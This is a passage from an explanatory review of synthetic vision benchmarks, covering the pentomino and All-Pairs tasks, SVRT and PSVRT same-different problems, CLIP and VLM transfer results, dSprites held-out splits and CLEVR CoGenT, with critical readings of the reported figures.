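Ramapuram and Webb credit four techniques. Batch normalization standardizes each unit's output over the current batch of images, like the step in the middle of the structured network, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Exponential linear units leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative input x into eˣ − 1, so a unit can keep learning when its input is negative. The Adam optimizer gives each weight its own step size, based on running averages of the weight's recent gradients and their squares. Xavier initialization draws the starting weights from a range that depends on how many connections enter and leave a layer, so that signals don't grow or shrink much as they pass through the network.

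Little of this was entirely new. Gülçehre and Bengio had already tried standardization and several optimizers that adapt the step size, though not Adam. Xavier initialization comes from a 2010 paper by Xavier Glorot and Bengio.

The 2018 experiments don't show which of the four techniques mattered. Ramapuram and Webb compared a network that had all four with an older design whose layers also differed, and they did not remove the techniques one at a time. Batch normalization is a plausible candidate because the structured network had failed completely without standardization, but that was a different network from the one they tested.

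Jo, Verma and Bengio (2018) found in *Modularity Matters* that batch normalization does not enable every network to solve the task. They gave each pentomino one of ten colours at random, which multiplies its possible appearances by ten, and trained on only 20,000 images. VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers and 20 million parameters, had a test error of 34.0% even with batch normalization. Three ResNets, convolutional networks with extra connections that carry a layer's input past it, had errors between 30.3% and 34.6%.

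A much smaller network, with 193,000 parameters, had an error of 0.88%. It is a mixture of experts, in which several small subnetworks process the same input and another network sets the weight of each one's output. Jo and colleagues suggest that separate experts interfere less with one another's learning. This is plausible but unproven, because their network also differs from the others in other ways. The result is still a large improvement on 2016, when the structured network *with* hints got 30.7% of its test images wrong after training on the same number of images, which were black and white.

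Jo and colleagues also tested whether the networks could tell if two handwritten digits had the same parity (both even or both odd). The conventional networks ranked differently on this task. VGG19 had an error of 2.27%, while a 26-layer ResNet averaged 31.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points over five random starts. Three runs at chance and two good ones would give about those figures. If that is what happened, the ResNet's success depended on its random starting weights.

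### What the solution refutes

Ramapuram and Webb present their 2018 result as a refutation of earlier work that, in their summary, suggested neural networks could not solve some problems without the guidance of human insight. That summary fits the phrase "almost impossible", which the 2018 result disproves. It fits the conclusion of the 2016 paper less well, because Gülçehre and Bengio left open there whether a network could succeed without hints, as the 2018 network later did.

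The milder claim, that hints make the task easier to learn, still holds. With 80,000 images, the structured network with hints made about a hundredth as many errors as the new network without them. The solution has little bearing on whether people need guidance from others to learn abstract concepts, since nobody learns a concept from hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures.

Ramapuram and Webb also rebuilt the older network and found that it made progress after more than 1,000 passes through the training images. The rebuilt network probably differed from the original, so this may not show that the original experiments, some of which lasted only 8 or 20 passes, stopped too early. Ramapuram and Webb describe the original as fully connected, with layers of 2,050, 11 and 1,024 units, and say their own network is 98.5% smaller. A plain network with those layers would have about 8.4 million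 weights, which roughly fits that figure. But the original structured network shares its weights between blocks and has only about 875,000, which would make their own network 85% smaller. The rebuilt version may therefore have reduced the whole image to 11 numbers, whereas the original had 11 for every block. That would also explain why the rebuilt version was so slow, when the original had already reached 6.7%.

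It is also unclear which accuracy Ramapuram and Webb's graph shows, because they call it test accuracy in the caption and training accuracy in the text. Progress on the training images would not be surprising, since several of the older networks had learned their training images perfectly. If the graph does show test accuracy, and the rebuilt network was a plain one, then even a generic design without the newer techniques can start to learn the task if trained for long enough.

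*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) uses a version of the task with two pentominoes and tests the networks on shapes that never appeared in training. It compares "lazy" learning, in which a network's internal features hardly change from their random start, with "rich" learning, in which they change greatly. The richer networks learned the task more easily and needed substantially fewer training shapes to handle new ones. Their accuracy also declined more slowly as the images became larger.

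A failure on a generated task is thus evidence about a model together with its training recipe (including the optimizer, starting weights and length of training), its data budget and the techniques available at the time. Gülçehre and Bengio's measurements are still valid for the networks they tested, but it was a mistake to extend them to standard methods in general.

### The All-Pairs task

After solving the old task, Ramapuram and Webb proposed a harder one, called N-K All-Pairs. Each image contains 2N white symbols of up to K types on a black background. The answer is "true" if every symbol can be paired with another of its own type, with no symbol used twice.

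In the 4-4 version, each image has eight symbols, each a circle, line, cross or angle. Suppose an image contains four circles, two lines and two crosses. The circles make two pairs, the lines one and the crosses one, so the answer is "true", even though there are no angles. If an angle replaces one of the lines, the angle and the remaining line are unpaired, so the answer is "false".

The answer is "true" exactly when every type of symbol appears an even number of times, counting zero as even, because each pair uses up two symbols of one type and an odd count always leaves one over. Changing the type of any one symbol in a "true" image makes it "false", so a model has to identify all eight symbols correctly. If it recognised each symbol with 99% accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would identify all eight correctly in only 92% of images (0.99⁸).

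The symbols also vary far more than pentominoes. A pentomino has eight appearances, whereas the cross has about 45,000 and the angle about 39,000. The symbols can lie anywhere as long as they don't overlap, and the 4-4 version has roughly 10²⁸ possible images. Yet each half of the task is easy by itself. A simple convolutional network trained on 350,000 samples learned to distinguish all 18 symbols in the full set perfectly, and a fully connected network easily solved the 4-4 version when Ramapuram and Webb gave it the count of each symbol type. The difficulty comes from learning both halves together from a single yes-or-no label, as in the matching task.

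The table gives the average test accuracy on the 4-4 version after training on 100 million images. Inception v3 is another convolutional network, and the "plain convolutional network" is a variant of Ramapuram and Webb's own model, TypeNet. A Relation Network applies the same small network to every pair of positions in the image and adds up the results, a design that seems well suited to a task about pairs.

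| Model | Parameters | Runs | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeNet | 918,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Expert human | – | 1 | 99 | – |
| Relation Network | 630,000 | 10 | 86.7 | 7.8 |
| Plain convolutional network | 9.9 million | 4 | 80.8 | 9.3 |
| Inception v3 | 22 million | 10 | 80.3 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 21 million | 10 | 78.8 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 10 | 71.1 | 15.7 |
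| VGG19 | 139 million | 6 | 50.9 | 0.2 |
| VGG16 | 134 million | 3 | 50.6 | 0.2 |

No run of a conventional model exceeded 92%. The human figure comes from one person, who made one mistake in 100 images and took eight or nine seconds on each, so it is only a rough estimate.

Batch normalization can make such scores misleading during training. When the network is evaluated, batch normalization uses running averages of each unit's output. Apple's *all-pairs* code contains the generator and TypeNet, and according to its documentation, these averages are often wrong while the weights are still changing. The code therefore plots the highest validation accuracy rather than the latest.

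### How TypeNet counts

TypeNet starts with four ordinary convolutional layers, which produce a list of features f(i) for each position i in the image. It then compares these features with 64 learned templates, the "types", and adds up each template's matches over the whole image. In the simplest form, the total for template t is

sₜ = Σᵢ wₜ · f(i)

where wₜ is the template and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If a template gave 1 for each cross and 0 everywhere else, its total would be the number of crosses. Training need not produce templates as clean as that, because the fully connected layers at the end can combine several totals. (TypeNet also computes totals from two versions of the match scores in which each score gives way to the highest one nearby, so these layers receive 192 numbers.)

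Adding up the matches keeps the information needed to apply the rule and discards the positions of the symbols, which don't affect the answer. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to count a cross in the top left corner separately from one in the bottom right. To test the value of this step, Ramapuram and Webb removed the templates and the sum and passed the features at every position directly to the final layers. The result, the plain convolutional network in the table, had an accuracy of 80.8%, although it had about ten times as many parameters. They also made one of its layers sample positions more coarsely, so the comparison is not exact, but the sum is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

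TypeNet gets no hints, but its design contains knowledge about the task. Ramapuram and Webb built it after confirming that counts were enough to solve the 4-4 version. They propose judging the knowledge in a solution by how much of the problem someone could infer from inspecting the model and its training. Someone inspecting TypeNet could guess that the number of each kind of object matters more than where the objects are. But the design is also useful elsewhere. A slightly larger version reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 77.7% for the plain convolutional network.

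TypeNet also needs a lot of data. One configuration took an average of 47.7 million training images to solve the 4-4 version completely. Images can be reused, though. When Ramapuram and Webb drew the 100 million training images from a fixed pool, they needed at least 100,000 different images to reach 90% test accuracy, and some runs reached 100% with 500,000.

### The unsolved versions

TypeNet becomes less reliable as the number of types and symbols grows. Its best configuration solved the 5-5 version in every run but the 6-6 version in only 20% of runs. Another configuration, which had always solved 4-4, consistently stopped improving at 94.6% accuracy on 5-5. No model solved 7-7, even with more templates or training on 200 million images. The highest accuracy on 7-7 was 98%, while the human expert again made one mistake in 100.

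The remaining errors were systematic. One network with 95% accuracy made mistakes only on "false" images, which it labelled "true". Each misclassified image had either a cross and a three-pointed star left over or one each of the symbols called theta and phi. The network probably counted crosses and stars partly together, and likewise thetas and phis, so one unpaired cross and one unpaired star added up to an even number. Other runs made different systematic errors, so the particular confusion seems to depend on the random start.

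In one caption, Ramapuram and Webb write that conventional networks "cannot solve" the 4-4 version, although they had just disproved a similar claim. Their main text allows that some conventional method may succeed. They close by inviting others to disprove their new claims, citing the philosopher Karl Popper for the view that such claims are probably false. Their comparison predates vision transformers, so it gives no evidence of how one would do on 7-7.

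## Judging whether two shapes are the same

The matching task and All-Pairs both draw on a fixed list of symbols, so a network can learn each symbol and then compare them. In a stricter test, the network must judge whether two shapes that never appeared in training are the same, so knowing particular shapes doesn't help. In Nautilus' *Same or different?*, the machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci describes sameness as about the simplest property of an image that doesn't depend on its features. Two blue triangles are the same as each other, and so are two red circles, though the pairs differ in both shape and color.

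The concept of sameness is basic. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which three-month-old infants and honeybees learned to distinguish displays of two identical objects from displays of two different ones. But a generator needs an exact definition of "same". The definition may require copies that match pixel for pixel, or allow one copy to be turned, resized or lit differently, and this choice determines which shortcuts a model can use.

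### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) measured how far learning programs lagged behind people at finding rules in pictures. Its Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) has 23 problems. In each problem, a hidden rule separates two categories of black-and-white images, each 128 by 128 pixels. The generator draws irregular closed outlines at random, so the shapes are new to everyone and no single outline reveals the category.

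Some rules concern position. In problem 4, a small shape lies either inside or outside a large one, and in problem 9, the largest of three shapes may or may not lie between the other two. Other rules concern whether shapes are the same. Each image in problem 1 contains two outlines, and in one category they are identical except for their position. In problem 21, the matching outlines also differ in rotation and size.

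Twenty people from Johns Hopkins University attempted all 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right, while earlier images stayed on the screen, sorted into the correct categories. They solved a problem if they gave seven right answers in a row within 35 images, and failed otherwise. Participants succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, and the run of seven began after an average of 6.27 images. Someone who guessed throughout would have about an 11% chance of such a run within 35 images, so luck may explain a few of the successes but not the overall result.

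The programs were a support vector machine and boosting, which here added up the votes of 1,000 simple tests. Both used three groups of measurements that Fleuret and colleagues had chosen: counts of black pixels in rectangles, statistics about edges, and the strength of repeating patterns at various scales. With ten examples of each category, the error rate of boosting was near 50% on every problem. With 10,000 examples and all the measurements, it was below 10% on 11 problems, between 10% and 25% on five, and above 25% on the other seven.

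Some of the machines' successes came from flaws in the images. Fleuret and colleagues had given both categories the same average number of black pixels, but other cues remained. In problem 8, the small shape lies inside the large one in only one category, so the black pixels are more spread out in the other category. A threshold on that spread gives an error rate of 9%.

### Matching copies without recognising shapes

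Problem 1 has a subtler shortcut, because its matching shapes are exact copies. If a copy of the image is laid over the original and shifted by the distance from one shape to the other, the first shape in the copy lands on the second shape in the original. When the shapes are identical, all of their black pixels line up, so exactly half of the black pixels in the image coincide with those in the copy. When the shapes differ, fewer than half do. A program can therefore try every shift long enough to move each shape clear of itself, and answer "same" if any of them makes half the black pixels coincide. It would always be right without describing either shape, and it would work equally well on new shapes.

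A Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, exposes the same cue. If S(ω) is the transform of one shape at frequency ω, and d is the shift between the two copies, the power of the whole image at that frequency is

P(ω) = 2 |S(ω)|² × (1 + cos(ω · d))

The term in brackets drops to zero at regular intervals, whatever the shape, so a pair of copies leaves evenly spaced dark stripes in the spectrum. Fleuret and colleagues noticed the effect in their results. On problem 1, boosting had an error rate of 42.7% with pixel counts, 12.6% with edge statistics added, and 1.6% with Fourier and wavelet measurements as well. The support vector machine still had a 40.2% error rate with the same measurements. According to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, another group later solved many of the sameness problems with only 20 training images by giving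 its model the Fourier spectrum instead of the pixels.

New shapes do not rule out this shortcut, but turned or resized copies do, because no shift will then line them up. On problem 21, boosting had an error rate of 49.6% with all the measurements. (People found it hard too. Seven of the 20 failed it, against one for problem 1.)

Even when the matching shapes are rotated copies, a model can use cruder cues to spot the pairs that don't match, such as a difference in area or outline length. One remedy is to use mirror images for the "different" pairs, since a mirror image has the same area, outline length and parts as the original. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) includes a test of this kind, in which a model must decide whether two objects are identical but rotated, or mirror images of each other.

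### Sameness against spatial relations

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on each of the 23 SVRT problems, using a million images per problem, and kept the best result for each. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and one of three filter sizes. They were consistently more accurate on problems about position than on problems about sameness, and on some sameness problems none did much better than chance. The shorter conference version, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018), contrasts this with human results on problem 20, in which one shape may be the reflection of the other. People found the rule after about six images, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

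The 23 problems also differ in the number and size of their shapes, so some may have been hard for reasons other than their rule. Kim and colleagues therefore wrote a new generator, the parametric SVRT (PSVRT), which uses the same images for two tasks, so any difference in difficulty must come from the rule. Each image contains small square patterns of random black and white pixels on a blank background. One task is to decide whether two patterns are identical, and the other is to decide whether they lie side by side or one above the other.

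Kim and colleagues started with two patterns of 4 by 4 pixels in an image of 60 by 60. They then varied the generator's three settings: the width of the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels, the width of the image from 30 to 180 pixels, and the number of patterns from two to six. When there were more than two patterns, "same" meant that at least two of them matched. For each value, they trained a network with four convolutional layers ten times, on 20 million images per run. They did not deliberately reuse any image, so training accuracy can stand in for test accuracy.

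On the position task, every run at every setting quickly approached 100%. On the sameness task, accuracy stayed at chance before jumping suddenly, and in many runs it never jumped. When the image was wider than 60 pixels, more than half the runs stayed at chance. In the runs that did learn, final accuracy fell as the image grew or the number of patterns rose. The size of the patterns made no visible difference. Larger networks reached higher accuracy when they learned, but fewer of their runs learned.

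Kim and colleagues explain this with "subtraction templates", filters that each have a positive region and a negative region. Identical patterns in the two regions cancel out, so any remainder means that the patterns differ. One template works for all patterns, but only for one arrangement, meaning a particular distance and direction from the first pattern to the second. That would explain why the size of the patterns didn't matter. Going from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion, but requires no new templates. Widening the image from 30 to 180 pixels raises the number of possible arrangements of two patterns from about 1,400 to about 62,000, and each would need its own template. On this account, the networks memorise arrangements rather than shapes, and don't learn the general rule for whether two shapes are the same.

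The argument is plausible but indirect, because Kim and colleagues inferred the templates from the learning curves and did not look for them inside the networks. Their account also predicts that adding more patterns should hardly matter, but final accuracy did fall. A full set of templates would solve the task correctly, though wastefully, so the finding is better described as inefficiency than as a lack of the concept of sameness. The networks already used better starting weights and the Adam optimizer, so adding these could not have helped.

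Kim and colleagues also split every image into separate images, each with one pattern in its original position, and ran each through a copy of the same convolutional network before comparing the results. The effect of image size disappeared. As in the experiments that replaced pentominoes with symbols, comparison was easy once the network no longer had to separate the items itself. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks need a way to separate objects, and suggested that brains do this through feedback, such as attention and working memory, which ordinary convolutional networks lack.

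### A deeper, pretrained network

Funke, Borowski and colleagues rejected the inference about feedback in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020). They tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network without feedback, on the original SVRT. The network was already trained on ImageNet photographs, and they fine-tuned it, continuing its training on each problem with 28,000 images instead of a million. It exceeded 90% accuracy on all 23 problems.

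This refuted the claim that convolutional networks cannot learn the sameness problems, and showed that the problems do not require feedback. The result includes problem 21, so matching shifted pixels cannot fully explain it. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a similar success from 2019, in which pretrained ResNets and a network modelled on the visual system exceeded 95% on problems 1, 5, 20 and 21 after fine-tuning on 400,000 images.

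Funke and colleagues had changed both the network's depth and its starting weights, so as a control they trained ResNet-50 from random weights. Accuracy dropped only slightly on all but one of the position problems but dropped further on the sameness problems, so pretraining was part of the reason for the success. The gap between the two kinds of problem also reappeared when they cut the training set to 1,000 images. They warn against treating that gap as a difference between networks and brains, because people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience.

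High accuracy on images from one generator can still be misleading. In another experiment in the same paper, Funke and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 to distinguish closed outlines from open ones among stray lines, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. When they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, accuracy in most cases fell almost to chance. A second network, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still got close to 90%. The stray lines were all fairly long, so a short line with a loose end meant that the outline was open, and neither network needed to trace an outline all the way round.

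### Testing on other kinds of shape

The SVRT result did not show whether a network trained on one kind of shape could judge whether shapes of another kind were the same. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), a 2022 study by Puebla and Bowers found that it often could not. Their networks, including deep ResNets, did well on images similar to the training set but much worse on sameness tasks drawn in a different style. The 2025 paper claims that convolutional networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones.

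Tartaglini and colleagues varied the architecture, the pretraining and the shapes within one study. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, starting each from random weights, from ImageNet training or from CLIP's training on 400 million captioned images. They made four sets of images: squiggles like the outlines in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each set had 1,600 objects, split so that no test object appeared in training. They trained each model on 6,400 images from one set to judge whether two objects were the same, meaning identical pixel for pixel.

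Both architectures remained at chance on new squiggles when trained from random weights, which reproduces the older failures. Both were nearly perfect on new objects of the kind they had trained on when they started from CLIP. The table shows the CLIP models' median accuracy (%) over five runs on every kind of object.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographed objects |
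|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Vision transformer | Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Vision transformer | Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Vision transformer | Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | Squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Characters | 82.1 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
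| ResNet-50 | Coloured shapes | 56.0 | 78.1 | 98.1 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Photographed objects | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |

The transformer trained on squiggles could judge photographs of objects almost perfectly, but the one trained on photographs was at chance on squiggles. The plainest shapes, with neither colour nor texture, were the best training data. These results are medians, and one of the five transformers fine-tuned on squiggles did substantially worse than the rest on other kinds of shape.

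Tartaglini and colleagues recognised that their models might only be matching pixels, so they rendered 1,024 scenes in Blender, each with two objects on a table. The objects in a "same" pair stood at different angles and were lit differently, so they never matched pixel for pixel. Without further training, the CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80 to 90%, while the other models, including the CLIP ResNets, did not transfer reliably. This is good evidence that the transformers were not just matching pixels, but weaker evidence that they compared shapes, because the 16 objects also differed in colour and texture.

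The study doesn't establish which part of CLIP's training mattered. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest it was the number and variety of the images, or captions with phrases like "two of". CLIP had much of the ability before fine-tuning. A linear classifier on its unaltered features reached 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the image set.

### Sameness in vision-language models

Researchers can ask a VLM in words whether two shapes are the same, without fine-tuning it on sameness. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading VLMs of the time on shapes extracted automatically from photographs and placed in synthetic scenes. The models recognised shapes far less reliably than people did. They were much better on the outlines of recognisable objects than on abstract shapes, whereas people were nearly perfect on both. The models may do worse on abstract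 shapes because they have no words for them, whereas they can match two outlines of a dog through the word "dog".

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found that, relative to human performance, VLMs were significantly better at recognising outlines, silhouettes and letters than at judging simple elements such as line length and circle size. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* attributes such differences to a weakness in processing a scene one part at a time. This is similar to Kim and colleagues' view that comparison depends on attending to separate objects.

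These results all date from 2025, and newer VLMs may well do better. The 2018 finding that networks with a few convolutional layers struggle to judge sameness still holds for those networks, but no longer describes vision models in general.

### An abstract relation or a broad measure of similarity

Tartaglini and colleagues interpret their best model as evidence that networks can acquire a general concept of equality. A more modest reading is that the model computes a description of each item, measures how similar the two descriptions are, and outputs "same" when the similarity passes a threshold. This method would also work on new shapes if the descriptions were detailed enough to distinguish them.

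In the coloured set, a "different" pair differed in colour, texture and shape, so a model could learn to compare any one of these and ignore the rest. In another experiment in the same study, Tartaglini and colleagues tested their transformers on pairs that matched in only some of these respects. They also tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same shapes in plain grey. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled "same". Under the study's definition, this should be 100 in the last row and 0 in all the others.

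| What the two objects share | Random start, coloured shapes | CLIP, coloured shapes | CLIP, grey shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Texture | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Texture and shape | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| Colour | 86 | 12 | 0 |
| Colour and shape | 87 | 41 | 47 |
| Colour and texture | 96 | 89 | 2 |
| Colour, texture and shape | 97 | 100 | 100 |

The model with a random start had learned to compare little besides colour. The CLIP model trained on coloured shapes made no errors when the objects matched completely or not at all, but it answered "same" for 89% of pairs that had different shapes but the same colour and texture. It answered "same" more often with each property the objects shared, as it would if it added up similarities and gave colour the most weight. Training on grey shapes removed most of the reliance on colour and texture, but that model also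 answered "same" for nearly half the pairs that differed only in texture.

The uneven transfer between sets also fits the similarity account. Photographs of different objects differ in many ways, so a model trained on them can separate them with a coarse comparison, which then fails on squiggles. Training on squiggles requires a finer comparison, which also works on photographs. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute part of the failure on squiggles, but not all of it, to a misplaced threshold.

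Graded errors don't rule out that a model has learned an abstract relation of sameness, because the training images never settled how to treat partial matches, and people also confuse nearly identical objects. High accuracy on new shapes doesn't show that a model has learned the relation if the "different" pairs are obviously different. A generator could make those pairs gradually more alike, for several kinds of shape, to test where each model begins to fail. If the models compare by overall resemblance, that point should depend heavily on the kind of shape they trained on. A harder test is to show a model two pairs and ask whether they match, meaning that both are "same" pairs or both are "different" pairs. Resemblance between the pairs doesn't help here, because two red circles look nothing like two blue triangles, but both are "same" pairs.

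## Testing combinations left out of training

A model that judges new shapes correctly cannot have memorised them. Researchers can check for memorisation in a similar way by testing new combinations of familiar shapes and colours. For example, they might train a model on red squares and blue circles, then test it on blue squares. Getting such held-out combinations right is usually called compositional generalisation.

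If the training images show only red squares and blue circles, a model can use colour as a shortcut for identifying shape. Adding red circles removes the shortcut, because colour and shape then vary separately, and blue squares are still new to the model. For k factors with two values each, the smallest training set of this kind has k + 1 combinations, consisting of a starting combination and, for each factor, one that changes only that factor. With ten factors, a model trained on 11 combinations would have to generalise to the other 1,013.

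### How much to leave out

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) provides one image of every combination of shape, size, rotation and position for such tests. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a white square, ellipse or heart. There are 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, for a total of 737,280 images (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32).

A tester can leave out a single cell of this grid, such as the heart at one size, rotation and position. This is an easy test, because the training set still contains the same heart one step to the left. Leaving out a whole region makes the test harder. Removing every heart rotated by less than 180 degrees takes out a sixth of the images (122,880), and most of them then have no close neighbours in the training set. A tester can also leave out a value altogether, for example by removing every heart. This tests extrapolation,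 because the training set lacks the value itself, not just some of its combinations.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) turn these differences into a scale. For each test image, they count how many factor values it shares with the most similar training image. Their index c is the smallest count that the test allows. Suppose the factors are shape, size and colour, and a test image shows a small blue cube. With c = 2, training includes small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, and only the combination of all three values is new. With c = 1, a pair may also be new, so training might contain no small cubes. A model that treats "small cube" as a single property can pass with c = 2 but not with c = 1.

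Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six image sets, keeping the number of training images and combinations fixed as c changed. At c = 0 (extrapolation), no network generalized properly. When the test combinations had all occurred in training, almost every network was perfect. On dSprites and Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), which has 480,000 images of coloured objects, most networks reached about 100% at intermediate values of c but performed poorly at c = 1. Two studies of "new combinations" can therefore get opposite results from the same network if they leave out different parts of the grid.

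### A pentomino set for separating two explanations

A failure on dSprites can have two causes, as Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) explain in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*. A network trained on hearts at only half the rotations may be unable to combine "heart" with a new angle. Or it may identify the shape and angle correctly but be unable to draw the heart's notch pointing in a new direction. It can't learn to draw the notch from the other two shapes, because the dSprites shapes share few details. The notch, the ellipse's curve and the square's right angles each appear in only one shape.

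Montero and colleagues therefore built a set from the twelve pentominoes. (Unlike Arcade Universe, this set doesn't count mirror images as different shapes.) Every outline consists of straight lines, outward corners and inward corners, except the straight bar's, which has no inward corners. A pentomino turned by 198 degrees has edges at the same angles as one turned by 18 degrees, so a new rotation uses the same parts in a new arrangement.

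The set has 12 shapes, 40 rotations in steps of 9 degrees and 20 positions in each direction. The paper gives the total as 960,000 images, which is correct for five sizes (12 × 40 × 20 × 20 × 5). But its list of sizes has six entries, from 1.5 to 3.0 in steps of 0.3, and six sizes would make 1,152,000 images. The list is probably wrong, because the paper repeatedly gives the number of sizes as five.

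The models in this study are autoencoders, which compress an image and then redraw it. A Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) compresses the whole image into one list of numbers. Slot Attention is "object-centric", meaning that it divides the image among several lists, called slots, which compete for each part of the picture, and draws the contents of each slot separately. FgSeg, a simplified version with a single slot, separates the figure from the background. The table gives the error in the redrawn images, which is comparable only within a dataset.

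| Dataset | Left out of training | Model | Error, familiar combinations | Error, left-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Pill shape in half the colours | Slot Attention | 1.63 | 9.76 |
| 3D Shapes | Pill shape in half the colours | WAE | 18.66 | 180.34 |
| dSprites | Heart at half the rotations | Slot Attention | 1.50 | 3.06 |
| dSprites | Heart at half the rotations | WAE | 7.10 | 14.20 |
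| Pentominoes | F, P, T and W at half the rotations | FgSeg | 1.11 | 2.15 |
| Pentominoes | F, P, T and W at half the rotations | WAE | 5.30 | 10.55 |

Montero and colleagues consider the object-centric models successful on 3D Shapes and on the pentominoes. They report a partial failure on dSprites, where Slot Attention seemed to find the right shape and angle but drew the heart badly. They conclude that the missing details caused the failure.

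The averages in the table support this less clearly than the pictures do. By the paper's rule of thumb, dSprites images with an error below about 10 usually look the same as the originals, so 3.06 is hardly a failure. On both dSprites and the pentominoes, every model's error roughly doubled on left-out combinations. The object-centric models had lower errors on them mainly because their errors were already lower on the combinations used in training. In the redrawn pentominoes, though, the WAE failed systematically at rotations far from the trained ones, while FgSeg didn't confuse shapes or angles. Each test used only one random start.

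Redrawing a shape is also different from recognising it. Classifiers using FgSeg's internal representations identified the shape correctly for 97.7% of familiar combinations but only 49.92% of left-out ones. Montero and colleagues suggest in their main text that the model learns abstract representations, but in the appendix they conclude that its representations "are not abstract after all", which better fits the low score on left-out combinations.

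FgSeg could even redraw shapes that were missing from training. Its error was 2.47 with one new shape, 2.63 with three and 6.37 with six, compared with 1.25 to 1.65 on familiar shapes. In the grid's terms, this is extrapolation, which no network managed in Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments. But those networks had to label the factor values, and a network can't learn the label for a value missing from its training data. FgSeg only had to rearrange familiar lines and corners to redraw a new shape such as a W.

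### CLEVR and its swapped colours

With several objects in the picture, researchers can test new combinations by asking questions. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, generated 100,000 scenes in Blender, each with three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The program records every object's properties and position, and also writes about a million questions with their answers. (The later CLEVR-XAI uses scenes of this kind to check explanation methods.)

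Each question corresponds to a small program that runs on the recorded scene and returns the answer. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", the program is

query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))

It runs from the inside out. Suppose a scene has a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube at the front.

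1. "scene" returns all three objects.
2. "filter_shape" keeps the cylinder, and "unique" confirms that there is only one.
3. "relate" returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube. ("Behind" means further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground.)
4. The outer "filter_shape" keeps only cubes, so the large cube remains, and "unique" confirms that it is the only one.
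5. "query_color" returns "brown".

Since both cubes are brown, a model could get this answer without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues therefore removed steps from each program as long as the answer stayed the same. In this example, the shortened question is "What color is the cube?" On questions about an object's properties, the models' errors rose with the length of the shortened question but not with the length of the original, so long questions were often easier than their length suggested.

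Johnson and colleagues tested new combinations by generating two more versions of CLEVR, now called the CoGenT split (Compositional Generalization Test). In version A, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In version B, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres have all eight colours in both versions, so a model trained on A learns every colour and every shape.

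The best model combined a pretrained convolutional network with a network that processed the question, and it could focus on parts of the image. After training on A, it named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time on A but only 51% on B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres stayed about the same. It seems to have used both the visible colour and the shape, because it would have scored zero on B if it had chosen only among the colours each shape had in training, and its accuracy would not have dropped if it had ignored shape. On questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, which the swap did not change, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models showed no drop.

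Camposampiero and colleagues later tested networks on new combinations of properties in CLEVR images, although with a different task and split. They counted an answer as correct only if every property was right. A standard ResNet-18 reached 24.68%, and the best of the three designs they compared in detail reached 54.30%. That design processes each property partly in separate layers.

### Whether separating the factors helps

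Johnson and colleagues took the drop on version B as a sign that their models had not learned to separate colour from shape. Many researchers have tried to fix this with disentangled representations, which use separate numbers for each factor of variation. A model can then represent an unfamiliar blue square by combining its existing values for "blue" and "square". Matthey and colleagues made dSprites to test whether models can learn such representations without labels.

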